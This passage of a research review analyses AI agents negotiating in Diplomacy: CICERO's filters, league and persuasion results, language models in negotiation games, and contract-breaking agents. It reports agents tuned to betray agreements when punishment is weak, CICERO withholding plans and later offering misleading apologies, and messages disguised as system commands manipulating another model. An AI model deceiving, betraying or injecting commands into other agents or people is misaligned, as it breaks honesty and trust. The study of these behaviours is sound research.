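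The last major filter estimates how a message would affect CICERO's expected score. The choice of message makes a clear difference in about 15 percent of cases. To find these cases, CICERO takes eight drafts and predicts how the recipient would play after reading each one. It then calculates how well its planned orders would do against that play. If the scores for the best and worst drafts differ enough, it removes the worst three drafts and picks one of the others at random.

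This filter makes CICERO less likely to warn a victim of an attack. If a draft reveals an attack on Munich, the planner may predict that Germany will defend Munich, which lowers the draft's value. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce a plan to play rock. The filter can therefore remove a message for being accurate, if the recipient would use the information against CICERO. Experts compared pairs of messages, and in 62 percent of the pairs where they had a preference, they preferred the message that the filter kept.

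Simpler rules block insults, exact repetitions and strings of very short messages. They also block about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because human players often chat about these topics and CICERO has no information about them.

Experts rated the messages higher with these measures, but the measures did not raise CICERO's score in simulated games. Against six imitation agents, CICERO averaged 32.0 percent of the points. A version without intents or any filters averaged 35.5 percent, and one without the nonsense filters averaged 35.8 percent. The researchers attribute this to how the imitation agents responded to messages. Friendly players exchange many messages in human games, so the agents had learned to be friendly to anyone who wrote to them often, almost regardless of the content. With fewer filters, CICERO sent more messages, which made its opponents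 friendlier. Against six copies of CICERO, removing the intents and filters made no measurable difference. The evidence for intents is therefore the ratings of message quality, since the simulations could not show how people would react to a partner that wrote nonsense or contradicted itself.

### How a reply changes the plan

To show how CICERO adapts, Bakhtin and colleagues use a position in which it plays France and is fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. CICERO proposes that they call off the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then give it three different replies.

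| England's reply | CICERO's calculation | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|---|
| England will leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea with a probability of 85% | Withdraw the fleet as agreed and start moving armies away from the coast |
| England cannot trust CICERO, which has fought it all game | England will attack with a probability of about 90% | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
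| England will leave the Channel if CICERO moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make CICERO too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The board is the same in all three cases, so the differences in the plans come from the replies. After a friendly reply, the imitation network assigns a higher probability to an English withdrawal, and the planner then finds it safe for CICERO to withdraw too. England also sounds friendly in the third reply, but asks for more than CICERO can safely give. CICERO therefore rejects that part of the deal but still withdraws its fleet.

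Brown and colleagues measured this effect more broadly in CICERO's league games by comparing its final orders with those it would have given before any talks that turn. They counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. CICERO gave or received such support 2.1 times per game with its pre-talk orders and 2.6 times with its final orders. The people in these games averaged 3.5. Talking thus helped CICERO coordinate, but it still coordinated less well than people did.

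The league's five-minute turns limited replanning. CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message, so the researchers gave each of the six conversations its own computer and used another to update the orders. A new message from France interrupted only the computer that was writing to France, so a message to Germany could rest on a slightly outdated plan. CICERO's orders could also change after its last message to Germany, so a statement that matched the plan when CICERO sent it could still turn out false.

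Another network decided when CICERO should write and to whom. The top 5 percent of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the researchers added rules that made CICERO write more than it would have by copying the average. In the first two years of the game, for instance, it tried to write to every player at the start of each turn.

### Results in the league

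Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Each game lasted at most eight game years and took less than two hours. CICERO faced 82 different people and sent about 130 messages per game, according to Meta. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. An equal share would have been 14.3 percent.

CICERO ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35.1 percent over 11 games. It was in the top 10 percent of everyone who played more than once. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants held within the league.

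Many of CICERO's opponents played only a few games, and they did worse than the regulars. In the supplement's individual results, the 18 people who played at least five games averaged 14.4 percent, weighted by number of games, while the other 64 averaged 10.0 percent. CICERO therefore scored about 1.8 times as much as the regular players, a large lead but smaller than the "more than double" in Meta's announcement.

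The paper gives no margin of error for the league score. Diplodocus had a standard error of 4 points over 50 games, and if CICERO's results varied as much, its standard error would be about 4.5 points. Its score would then be clearly above an equal share, but its exact rank would be uncertain. The score also does not measure how much the messages contributed, and Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that CICERO still won after they removed some of its ability to communicate.

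The players did not know that one of their opponents in these games was a program. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and the researchers told the players about CICERO after the experiment. They had waited partly because some people in an earlier experiment without messages had tried to find the program to attack it. No message during the games suggested that a player had recognised CICERO, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game.

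The short turns may have helped CICERO. Marcus and Davis argue that short turns favour computers because they leave less time for negotiation, and that people might still be better in longer games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also made players less likely to notice CICERO's mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones. They expect slower games, with longer and more detailed negotiations, to be harder for such a program.

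### What CICERO could not plan

CICERO reasoned about messages only through their effect on the current turn's moves. It had no model of how a message might strengthen or damage a relationship over the rest of the game. The value network took the board and recent orders as input, but not the conversations. Two positions with the same board and recent orders therefore received the same value, even if CICERO's neighbour trusted it in one and had just caught it lying about a third player in the other.

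CICERO nevertheless made agreements about later turns. In a conversation published by Meta, it played Germany and wanted France to give back Munich. France agreed to leave in the autumn if it could have Liverpool and CICERO would not attack London, and CICERO accepted. The planner had chosen moves only for the current turn, and the part of the intent about later moves came from a model that imitates people. CICERO kept no separate record of its promises, so the deal could influence its plans on later turns only through the conversation, which the imitation model still received as input.

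The intents also contained only moves, so the planner could not plan to ask a question, explain a reason or reveal information at the right moment. The language model did all of these things by imitating people. The researchers had considered intents that covered a message's tone or the moves of third players, but found that these would be harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to select.

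The filters also missed some errors. In one test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan" of that move. Italy replied that CICERO had suggested the move.

CICERO was also closely tied to the standard version of Diplomacy, because it had learned both its language and its expectations of other players from human games on one map. Marcus and Davis think that adapting it to a new map or new rules would have required many thousands of new human games and training almost from scratch. They point out that, by contrast, a program that learns Go entirely through self-play can be retrained for a larger board with little human work.

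## Persuasion and alliance-building

Suppose CICERO, playing Austria, offers to support an Italian attack on Bulgaria, and Italy attacks. If Italy intended to attack anyway, CICERO only *coordinated* that turn's moves, by telling Italy that help was coming. If Italy changed its orders because of the message, CICERO *persuaded* it. If the two keep helping each other for years, although either could gain by attacking the other, they have *sustained an alliance*. Matching orders are enough to show coordination. To show persuasion, researchers must know what Italy planned before the talks, and to show an alliance, they must follow both players over many turns.

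In CICERO's league games, talking led to slightly more successful supports between CICERO and other players, which is evidence of some coordination. The researchers had no record of what CICERO's opponents had planned before each round of talks, so the games do not show that CICERO persuaded them.

### CICERO's wins and its share of the seats

Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded such plans in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, with copies of CICERO in the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 CICERO seats. The researchers recruited the people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game and told them in advance that a computer was playing. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes for talks.

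CICERO won 20 of the 24 games (83 percent), but its copies held 59 percent of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had the same chance. It would then win 20 or more in only about one in a hundred such series, so CICERO was very probably the stronger player. Each copy won about 20 percent of the time, and each person at most 6 percent. The 83 percent win rate is the chance that one of several copies wins, not the chance that a single copy beats six people.

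The gap between people and CICERO also depended on which power they played. As Austria, people finished with an average of 1.0 supply centers and CICERO with 7.9. As Italy, they finished with 3.9 and 4.1. The researchers suggest that people keep up better when playing powers that require careful coordination, such as Italy. These averages come from few games. For example, people played England only five times. The copies of CICERO may have coordinated better with each other than with people, which would have helped them because they were usually the majority.

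### How often a suggestion changed a plan

The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the listener had not planned the move but then ordered it. For example, Germany plans to enter the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden. People entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and for CICERO the researchers used its logged intents. They found the suggestions by training a program to translate messages into a formal notation from which software could extract the suggested moves.

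About 8 percent of messages contained a suggestion of this kind, for people and CICERO alike. The table shows how often the suggestions succeeded.

| Speaker | Person listening | CICERO listening |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| CICERO | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as likely to follow a new suggestion from another person as one from CICERO, but CICERO sent far more messages. Combining these rates with the message counts suggests that CICERO changed people's plans about 60 times, while people changed each other's plans about 40 times. When checked against expert judgments, the software was correct in 81 percent of the cases it counted as persuasion, and it found 72 percent of the cases the experts identified. The software looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that players reached over a long conversation.

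CICERO's design may explain part of the gap. It proposes only moves that the recipient seems reasonably likely to make, so many of its suggestions probably matched what the recipient already planned. Such suggestions can help players coordinate, but they can never count as persuasion on this measure, so if the researchers counted them as attempts, including them lowered CICERO's success rate.

People may also have discounted advice from powers they took for bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players could reliably identify CICERO, with an F-score of 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots that players identified with the share of their bot guesses that were correct. If the researchers calculated it for bots in the usual way, a player who called all six opponents bots would have scored about the same, because most of them were bots.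 It is therefore unclear how well players could tell bots from humans.

Players' impressions fit the lower persuasion rate. In 42 survey responses, 52 percent disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31 percent disagreed that they had been able to do so with "other players".

### Whether talk helped CICERO win

The same researchers ran 180 games with CICERO in all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four could not. The three talkers all used the same kind of message, and each kind featured in 60 games:

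- ordinary CICERO messages in English
- only those messages about game actions that the researchers' software could interpret
- random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year

The researchers then estimated how the type of message and the assigned power affected a player's final number of supply centers. Messages about game actions did best, adding 0.2 centers compared with random messages, but the difference could be zero (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins through tactics and that its communication plays no clear role.

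The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Its interval does not rule out a gain of 0.9 centers, which is nearly a fifth of the 4.9 (out of 34) that an average player holds. The comparison with France shows only that some starting positions are much better than others. The baseline also used random messages rather than silence, and these may already provide some of the benefit of talking if CICERO, like the imitation agents in its developers' simulations, becomes friendlier toward anyone who writes often.

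A more serious limitation is that the listeners were copies of CICERO. CICERO followed only 7.0 percent of new suggestions from its copies and 8.6 percent of those from people. The planner that keeps it from following bad advice also makes it hard to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". An eloquent speaker would therefore do about as well with CICERO as a clumsy one. The games show that talk made little difference among copies of CICERO, but not how much it helped CICERO against people, who followed its suggestions more often.

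A direct test would restrict CICERO's messages in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 such games, which is only enough to detect a very large effect.

Talk mattered more in a game designed around negotiation. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) simplifies the board game Risk to four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions and sees only nearby territory. Players can make non-binding deals in private and send troops to strengthen an opponent. Language models from Google, OpenAI and xAI won 22.2 percent of games under normal rules. When the researchers barred one player from all negotiations, that player's win rate fell to 12.3 percent, a drop that chance would produce in about one in 80 such experiments.

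The barred player could neither make nor receive proposals, while its three rivals kept making deals. The loss therefore shows the effect of being left out of negotiations, not how persuasive the player would have been. The models were also much more receptive than CICERO, reaching a deal in 94 percent of their negotiations and accepting about two-thirds of deals without a counteroffer.

### What successful human players write

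In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy to study whether talk helps. They used a language model to label each message for eight tactics, then checked whether players who used a tactic in a given year gained supply centers that year.

| Tactic | Correlation with centers gained |
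|---|---|
| Discussing moves and plans | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive but weak, with the strongest accounting for less than 6 percent of the variation in gains. The correlations also don't show that the messages caused the gains. A player with many units and willing neighbours has more moves to discuss, and a player about to be eliminated may have nobody left to write to.

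Message length also complicates the results, because players who wrote more used more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues accounted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still positively linked to gains, but the links for reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts turned negative. Their equation also lets each tactic's effect vary with message length, so these positive and negative signs alone do not show a tactic's effect in a typical conversation.

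Li and colleagues compared each game's winner with a randomly chosen loser at times when the two held the same number of centers. The winners used the tactics more often, most clearly when they held five or six centers, so the difference is not only due to leading players having more to talk about. But winners may have had more cooperative neighbours, who gave them more reason to write.

The researchers then had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 situations from these games. Magistral, the largest, came closest to people's mix of tactics. All three used reassurance and personal thoughts less than people did. Training on 18,420 messages from successful phases of human games brought the models somewhat closer to people, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it improved their play. Writing more like people may not help much, since reassurance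 and personal thoughts are two of the tactics whose link with gains turned negative.

### General-purpose models as France

CICERO needed years of recorded human games, but the software presented in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. The software describes the board in text, including the legal moves, the nearest enemies and the paths to unowned supply centers. After each round of talks, each model rates every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.

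In the main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The games had three rounds of messages per turn and stopped in 1925. The score is the number of years survived plus the final number of centers, with a bonus for each year a win comes before 1925. The reported scores imply that years count from 1900, so a France that survives with its original three centers scores 28, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

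| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, though the top models' error margins overlap. The scores provide little evidence of how these models would do against people, because France is the easiest power to play and the six opponents were weak. Between 6 and 14 percent of the tested models' orders were invalid. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026.

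The other powers' goodwill ratings toward a player typically fell as its army grew. This makes sense in a game that only one player can win, but it means a successful player will tend to look like a bad diplomat. Duffy and colleagues therefore compared models at the same army size. In that comparison, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when its army was large, while Kimi-K2 did much worse. As they gained centers, all the models except Claude Opus 4 came to see the other players as enemies.

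With messages allowed, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, well within the margin of error. When the researchers removed all messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points, a gap that chance would produce about 2 percent of the time. They suggest that friendship may have held o3 back by making it less likely to take its allies' territory.

The results do not yet show that o3's friendships hurt its score. Its lead over Kimi-K2 grew by about 2.5 points when messages were removed, but the published margins imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 points for that change, so it may be due to chance. Even if the change is real, Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking than o3 did, and removing messages would then widen the gap even if o3's friendships had done it no harm. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare each model's own score with and without messages, and check whether o3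 passed up profitable attacks on its allies.

### Which appeals moved a weak model

Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion more directly. They set up a position in which all the other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one round of negotiation. They prescribed several methods of persuasion, one at a time, and tested each 20 times. An attempt counted as successful if another power changed its rating of Turkey from enemy to anything better.

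Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time. Sincere apologies also did much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. Messages disguised as system commands shifted the ratings more than twice as much as the most successful of these appeals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little except with the disguised commands.

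The result may reflect Mistral-Small more than persuasion in general, since it was the only listener. The researchers also measured something different from Wongkamjan and colleagues. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener improved its rating of Turkey in its own notes, even if only from "enemy" to "unfriendly". They did not check whether any power then called off an attack, so a listener could count as persuaded by an apology and still invade Turkey.

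Apologies apparently helped CICERO keep human allies too. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Zijlstra reports that when CICERO planned a move an ally would dislike, it often stopped writing to that ally because its filters rejected every draft that revealed the plan. On the next turn, it quite often opened with an apology, saying that it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often excused the move as an understandable mistake and kept working with CICERO, which was now in a better position. The excuse stopped working when CICERO used it several times with the same player.

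This is some evidence that CICERO could keep an alliance going after a setback, though Zijlstra gives no counts. CICERO did this without planning the relationship. Zijlstra presumes it learned the excuse from human games, where players often make one after a silence.

### Peace talk without joint attacks

Newer models propose alliances readily. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play all seven states in a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. The map has 27 supply centers, and a state wins by holding 14 or by having the most after 20 rounds. Chan mainly studied how the game changed when one state, Han, consulted divination texts such as the I Ching before giving orders, but the records of the 61 games also show how the models cooperated.

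Between 76 and 91 percent of Han's messages proposed peace or an alliance, depending on the version of the experiment. In a game, about 70 percent of the 21 possible pairs of states formed friendly ties. Yet in the four main versions, only 2 to 5 percent of Han's orders supported another state's unit. In the 11 games without divination texts, Han gave about nine such orders in total. It mostly held its position or moved its own units, and it never won.

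Han was also the smallest state, starting with two centers, so it had little help to give. It gave little support because it rarely used support orders, for itself or anyone else. In the games without divination texts, 37 percent of the support orders it did use helped another state, compared with 14.4 percent among people in full-press Diplomacy.

The friendly ties may therefore have been little more than agreements to leave each other alone. Such agreements are useful because they let a state move its units elsewhere. But allies in Diplomacy usually also attack someone together, and a state friendly with nearly everyone has few others left to attack. Chan's results come from a single model playing against copies of itself. The copies also carried over lessons from earlier games, so the games are not independent.

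Training can also reward a model for sending messages, whatever they achieve. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a large Qwen model that learned full-press Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for each center gained and 0.02 points for each message sent during movement turns, so fifty messages earned as much as one center. Its use of questions to gather information reliably distinguished early from late training, while its use of words such as "alliance" and "cooperation" was a weaker signal that could have been due to chance. A model trained with this kind of reward may write more without becoming a better ally, so researchers would have to look at its orders to see whether its alliances had improved.

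*Cooperate to Compete* compares models with people. In each of 82 games, one person played against three models, and the researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in every seat. People won 41.5 percent of their games. From the same positions, a mixed group of models won 22.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6 percent. People promised to send an opponent troops in about one in 16 deals, and the mixed group did so about six times as often.

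Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as people did despite promising troops in about half its deals, more than the mixed group, so people may not have won by giving less away. Both Gemini and people were more flexible than the mixed group. They negotiated with more opponents per game and were more willing to attack players they had negotiated with. When the models were told to deal with only one partner, their win rate fell from 22.2 to 16.7 percent, though this drop could be due to chance.

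Success in this game seems to depend on forming alliances and leaving them at the right time. The rules encourage this, because the first player to reach a secret goal wins alone. O'Neill and colleagues also raised the models' win rate to 30.9 percent by telling them to seek more support from opponents. The models then received about twice as many promises of support per deal, but also made more promises themselves.

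### Welfare Diplomacy

Standard Diplomacy is a poor test of lasting alliances for a similar reason, since only one player can reach 18 centers. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the rules so that all seven players can gain from peace. Each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to

$$\text{supply centers} - \text{military units}$$

A player with five centers and two units earns 3 points that year, while a player with five of each earns none. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible, whatever the others get. Players can therefore earn more points by disarming, but this makes them easier for their neighbours to attack.

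The researchers proved for a simplified map that peace can be stable. Every player takes one unowned center and then disbands all units in an agreed year. If somebody attacks or refuses to disarm, the others rebuild and take that player's centers. As long as this threat is credible, nobody gains by cheating. Disarming earlier lets everyone collect points for longer, but it also leaves more time for somebody to rearm. The arrangement fails if the players disarm two years before the end, because a cheater can then capture undefended centers before the others can respond.

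Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models in ten-year games, with the same model in all seven seats. They measured success by the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is zero if any player gets nothing, so a model cannot score well if a few players prosper at the expense of the rest. GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also beat players that moved at random. In both cases, the players succeeded mainly by disarming together. Several other models did no better than random play.

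The researchers then replaced one or two players with an exploiter. It behaved like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units in total, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for no-press Diplomacy and seized its neighbours' centers. Once it held more than ten centers, or with two years left, it disarmed and collected the points.

A single exploiter could profit against the language models, which kept disarming next to an obviously aggressive neighbour, failed to organise a joint defence, and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attacks began. They could agree on peace with copies of themselves but could not protect it from a player who broke it. The experiments used only five games per condition, and the models dated from 2023, so newer ones may defend themselves better. Testing this would also require an exploiter,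 because a model that can punish cheating may behave the same as one that cannot when it plays only with peaceful copies of itself.

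## Keeping and breaking promises

The exploiter in *Welfare Diplomacy* broke the peace because its designers had programmed it to. When a player in an ordinary game fails to do what it said it would, the reason is usually harder to establish. Suppose England promises that its fleet in Norway will support a German fleet moving from Skagerrak to Sweden. The players reveal their orders, the support is missing, and the German attack fails. This could have happened in at least four ways.

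| Case | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise never meant | England had already decided to use its fleet elsewhere | A plan, recorded before the message, that conflicts with it |
| Change of mind | England meant to help, then heard that Russia would attack Norway | A plan that matches the message, followed by a different plan |
| Misunderstanding | England thought the German fleet was coming from Denmark | Orders that fit England's reading of the conversation but not Germany's |
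| Botched order | England wrote the order wrongly, or the software rejected it | The order as England entered it, and England's plan just before |

England's broken promise to Germany can be a lie only if England never meant to keep it. But England can also deceive Germany by changing its mind and staying silent when it has time to give a warning, since it may then profit from a belief it knows is false. If a program's message contradicts its plan, that does not prove the message was a lie. CICERO's language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan it was given, although no part of the program had chosen them to mislead.

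Misunderstandings arise easily in English. In an example message from Wongkamjan and colleagues, England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg if it is in Sweden next turn, and adds "I will support you there". The researchers take "there" to mean Sweden, but Germany's player could take it to mean St Petersburg and later feel cheated.

### Contracts between programs

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, ruled out misunderstandings and mistaken orders by having agents exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. A contract lists the orders that each of two players may give on the next turn. Any other order breaks it, so a breach always comes from the agent's choice of orders. The researchers, mostly at DeepMind, took no-press agents trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning, stopped their training, and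 added software for negotiation.

The agents used one of two protocols. Under *Mutual Proposal*, two players can agree only on peace for the coming turn. Neither may then move into a province that the other occupies, enter or stay in the other's supply centers, or help anyone else do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and proposes peace if the contract improves its chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both propose it.

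Under *Propose-Choose*, a contract fixes every order that both players will give. Each agent offers one contract to each of the others, then picks a single contract from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same one, so an agent that makes greedy offers will usually lose its partner to somebody else. The agents rank contracts with the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard rule from game theory that favours the contract with the largest product

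$$(v_i - d_i)(v_j - d_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the two players' chances of winning with the contract, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their chances without it. If both have a 14 percent chance without a contract, one that raises these chances to 20 and 15 percent scores $6 \times 1 = 6$, while one that raises both to 17 percent scores $3 \times 3 = 9$, so the agents prefer the balanced one. The agents also estimate what each player could get from a deal with a third party, which raises $d$ for players with good alternatives.

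When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as non-negotiating agents under the Propose-Choose protocol and up to 1.56 times as often under the Mutual Proposal protocol.

### When punishment makes honesty pay

Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their contracts. A *Simple Deviator* agrees to contracts, then chooses its orders as though it had not. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the best reply, which may be an attack. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts and never reacted to a breach.

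The deviators depart from honest play after making a deal, when they choose their orders. The Simple Deviator ignores the contract, so an opponent could not tell its behaviour from forgetfulness. But both agents are designed so that an agreement never restrains them.

The researchers tested two defences. A *Binary Negotiator* refuses all further contracts with a player that has broken one with it. A *Sanctioning Agent* tries to hurt that player for the rest of the game. It chooses the orders that maximise

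$$V_i - \alpha V_j, \qquad \alpha = 1$$

where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning and $V_j$ the offender's. Suppose one set of orders would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20 percent chance and the offender with 15 percent, while another would leave them with 18 and 8 percent. An ordinary agent would choose the first set. The Sanctioning Agent chooses the second, because $18 - 8 = 10$ is more than $20 - 15 = 5$. It gives up 2 points of its own chances to take 7 from the offender.

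| How the other agents respond to a breach | How Conditional Deviators do against them |
|---|---|
| They carry on as before | They win two to three times as often |
| They refuse further contracts | Their advantage shrinks sharply, and in some line-ups they do worse |
| They punish | They win much less often once punishers outnumber them |

Conditional Deviators break a contract for even a slight gain, which provokes punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tuned the thresholds to maximize its win rate against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each setting.

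| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

If every game has a winner, an advantage of 1.7 percent amounts to only about one extra win in 400 games. The agent won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited until the other players were weak, so it might have won many of those games anyway.

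The Learned Deviator would score very well on a count of kept promises, but the researchers chose its thresholds purely for their effect on winning. It would presumably have broken more contracts if they had tuned it against players who never punish. Kramár and colleagues compare the timing of its betrayals with that of human players, who sometimes keep their word until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

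Punishment is also hard to sustain. In the example above, the Sanctioning Agent loses 2 points while the five uninvolved players gain 9 between them, so each player would rather someone else did the punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to stable. If agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing when it lost them too many points, or start breaking contracts themselves. In the experiments, only the victim of a breach responds to it. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or public reputations, could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

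### The price of CICERO's word

An agent that always keeps its contracts will not break one for any gain, while a Simple Deviator gives its contracts no weight at all. CICERO lies between them, because its selection rule added to the expected score 0.003 times the logarithm of the orders' probability in human play after the same conversation. Suppose that after a promise, the promised orders have a probability of 0.9 and an attack has a probability of 0.01. CICERO attacks if

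$$u_{\text{attack}} - u_{\text{promise}} > 0.003 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} = 0.003 \times \ln 90 \approx 0.0135$$

According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, the highest possible score in a game is 1 and the average is 1/7, or about 0.143. The loss from the promise is therefore 1.35 percent of the points in a game, or a little over 9 percent of an average player's score. That is noticeable but small by CICERO's own standards. A difference of 0.007 between the best and worst drafts was large enough to trigger its message filter.

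Suppose a game is about to end with six players on five supply centers each and one on four. Since scores depend on squared center counts, a player with five centers gets $25/166$, or 15.1 percent of the points. If that player takes a center from another player with five, the score rises to $36/168$, or 21.4 percent. The gain of 0.064 is almost five times what CICERO would give up to keep its promise. CICERO would break its word for a 22 percent chance of capturing that center, provided that a failed attack did not lower its score.

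The price rises slowly as the attack becomes more surprising. The table keeps the promised orders at 90 percent.

| Probability of the attack after the promise | Extra expected score needed to break the promise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0066 |
| 1% | 0.0135 |
| 0.1% | 0.0204 |
| 0.01% | 0.0273 |

CICERO may also have excluded very surprising attacks before choosing its move. It gathered up to 60 sets of orders for each player and kept the 35 most likely after the conversation, which could remove an attack that people almost never make after such a promise. The penalty for an unlikely attack was probably also higher on the first turn. The supplement describes multiplying the planner's values of $\lambda$ by ten on that turn so that CICERO would vary its openings as people do. If this included the $\lambda$ in the selection rule, the penalty in the example would have been 0.135, nearly an average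 player's whole score.

Part of the penalty for attacking does not come from the promise. If, without any talks, people in CICERO's position would have given the promised orders 60 percent of the time and attacked 20 percent of the time, that difference alone would have favoured the promised orders by $0.003 \times \ln 3$, or about 0.003, and the promise would have added only about 0.010.

A promise can also raise the attack's expected score, because a neighbour who believes it may leave a province unguarded, and CICERO uses the conversation to predict the neighbour's orders. If the promise adds 0.010 to the penalty on an attack and 0.030 to its expected score, CICERO is more likely to attack after making the promise than before. The loss of trust from breaking the promise has little effect on the calculation, since the network that evaluated future positions did not receive the conversations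 as input.

An agent disposed to keep its promises turns down some profitable betrayals because it promised. CICERO did this only when the profit was small. It kept its promises mainly because it usually promised moves it had already chosen as its best. Its reliability therefore depended on how much its plans changed between the message and the deadline, and on how accurately the language model described them. Its designers could have made CICERO more disposed to keep promises by recording each promise and either subtracting a fixed penalty for breaking it or ruling out orders that would break it, as Kramár and colleagues did with the agents that always kept their contracts.

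### Broken commitments in games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments in their 24 games between people and copies of CICERO. Their software extracted the moves a player had announced or agreed to and compared them with the orders that followed. Experts checked the software's results by reading about 4,800 messages. Of the 39 messages the software flagged, 20 were broken commitments, a *precision* of 0.51. The software caught 20 of the 28 broken commitments the experts found, a *recall* of 0.71.

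These two figures allow a rough correction. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds the missed cases. The last column uses a different correction, explained below.

| Sender and recipient | Flagged messages | Share flagged | Corrected, equal precision | Corrected, equal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 53 of 6,960 | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
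| Person to person | 35 of 2,276 | 1.54% | 1.10% | 1.60% |
| Person to CICERO | 63 of 5,151 | 1.22% | 0.88% | 1.16% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 77 of 13,319 | 0.58% | 0.42% | 0.25% |

The simple correction assumes that precision and recall are the same for people's messages as for CICERO's. It lowers every rate by the same proportion, so people still break commitments to each other twice as often as CICERO breaks them to people. But precision depends on how common real cases are. It may be more realistic to assume that the software wrongly flags the same share of people's and CICERO's harmless messages, which was about 0.4 percent in the experts' check. Under that assumption, people's rate is three times CICERO's.

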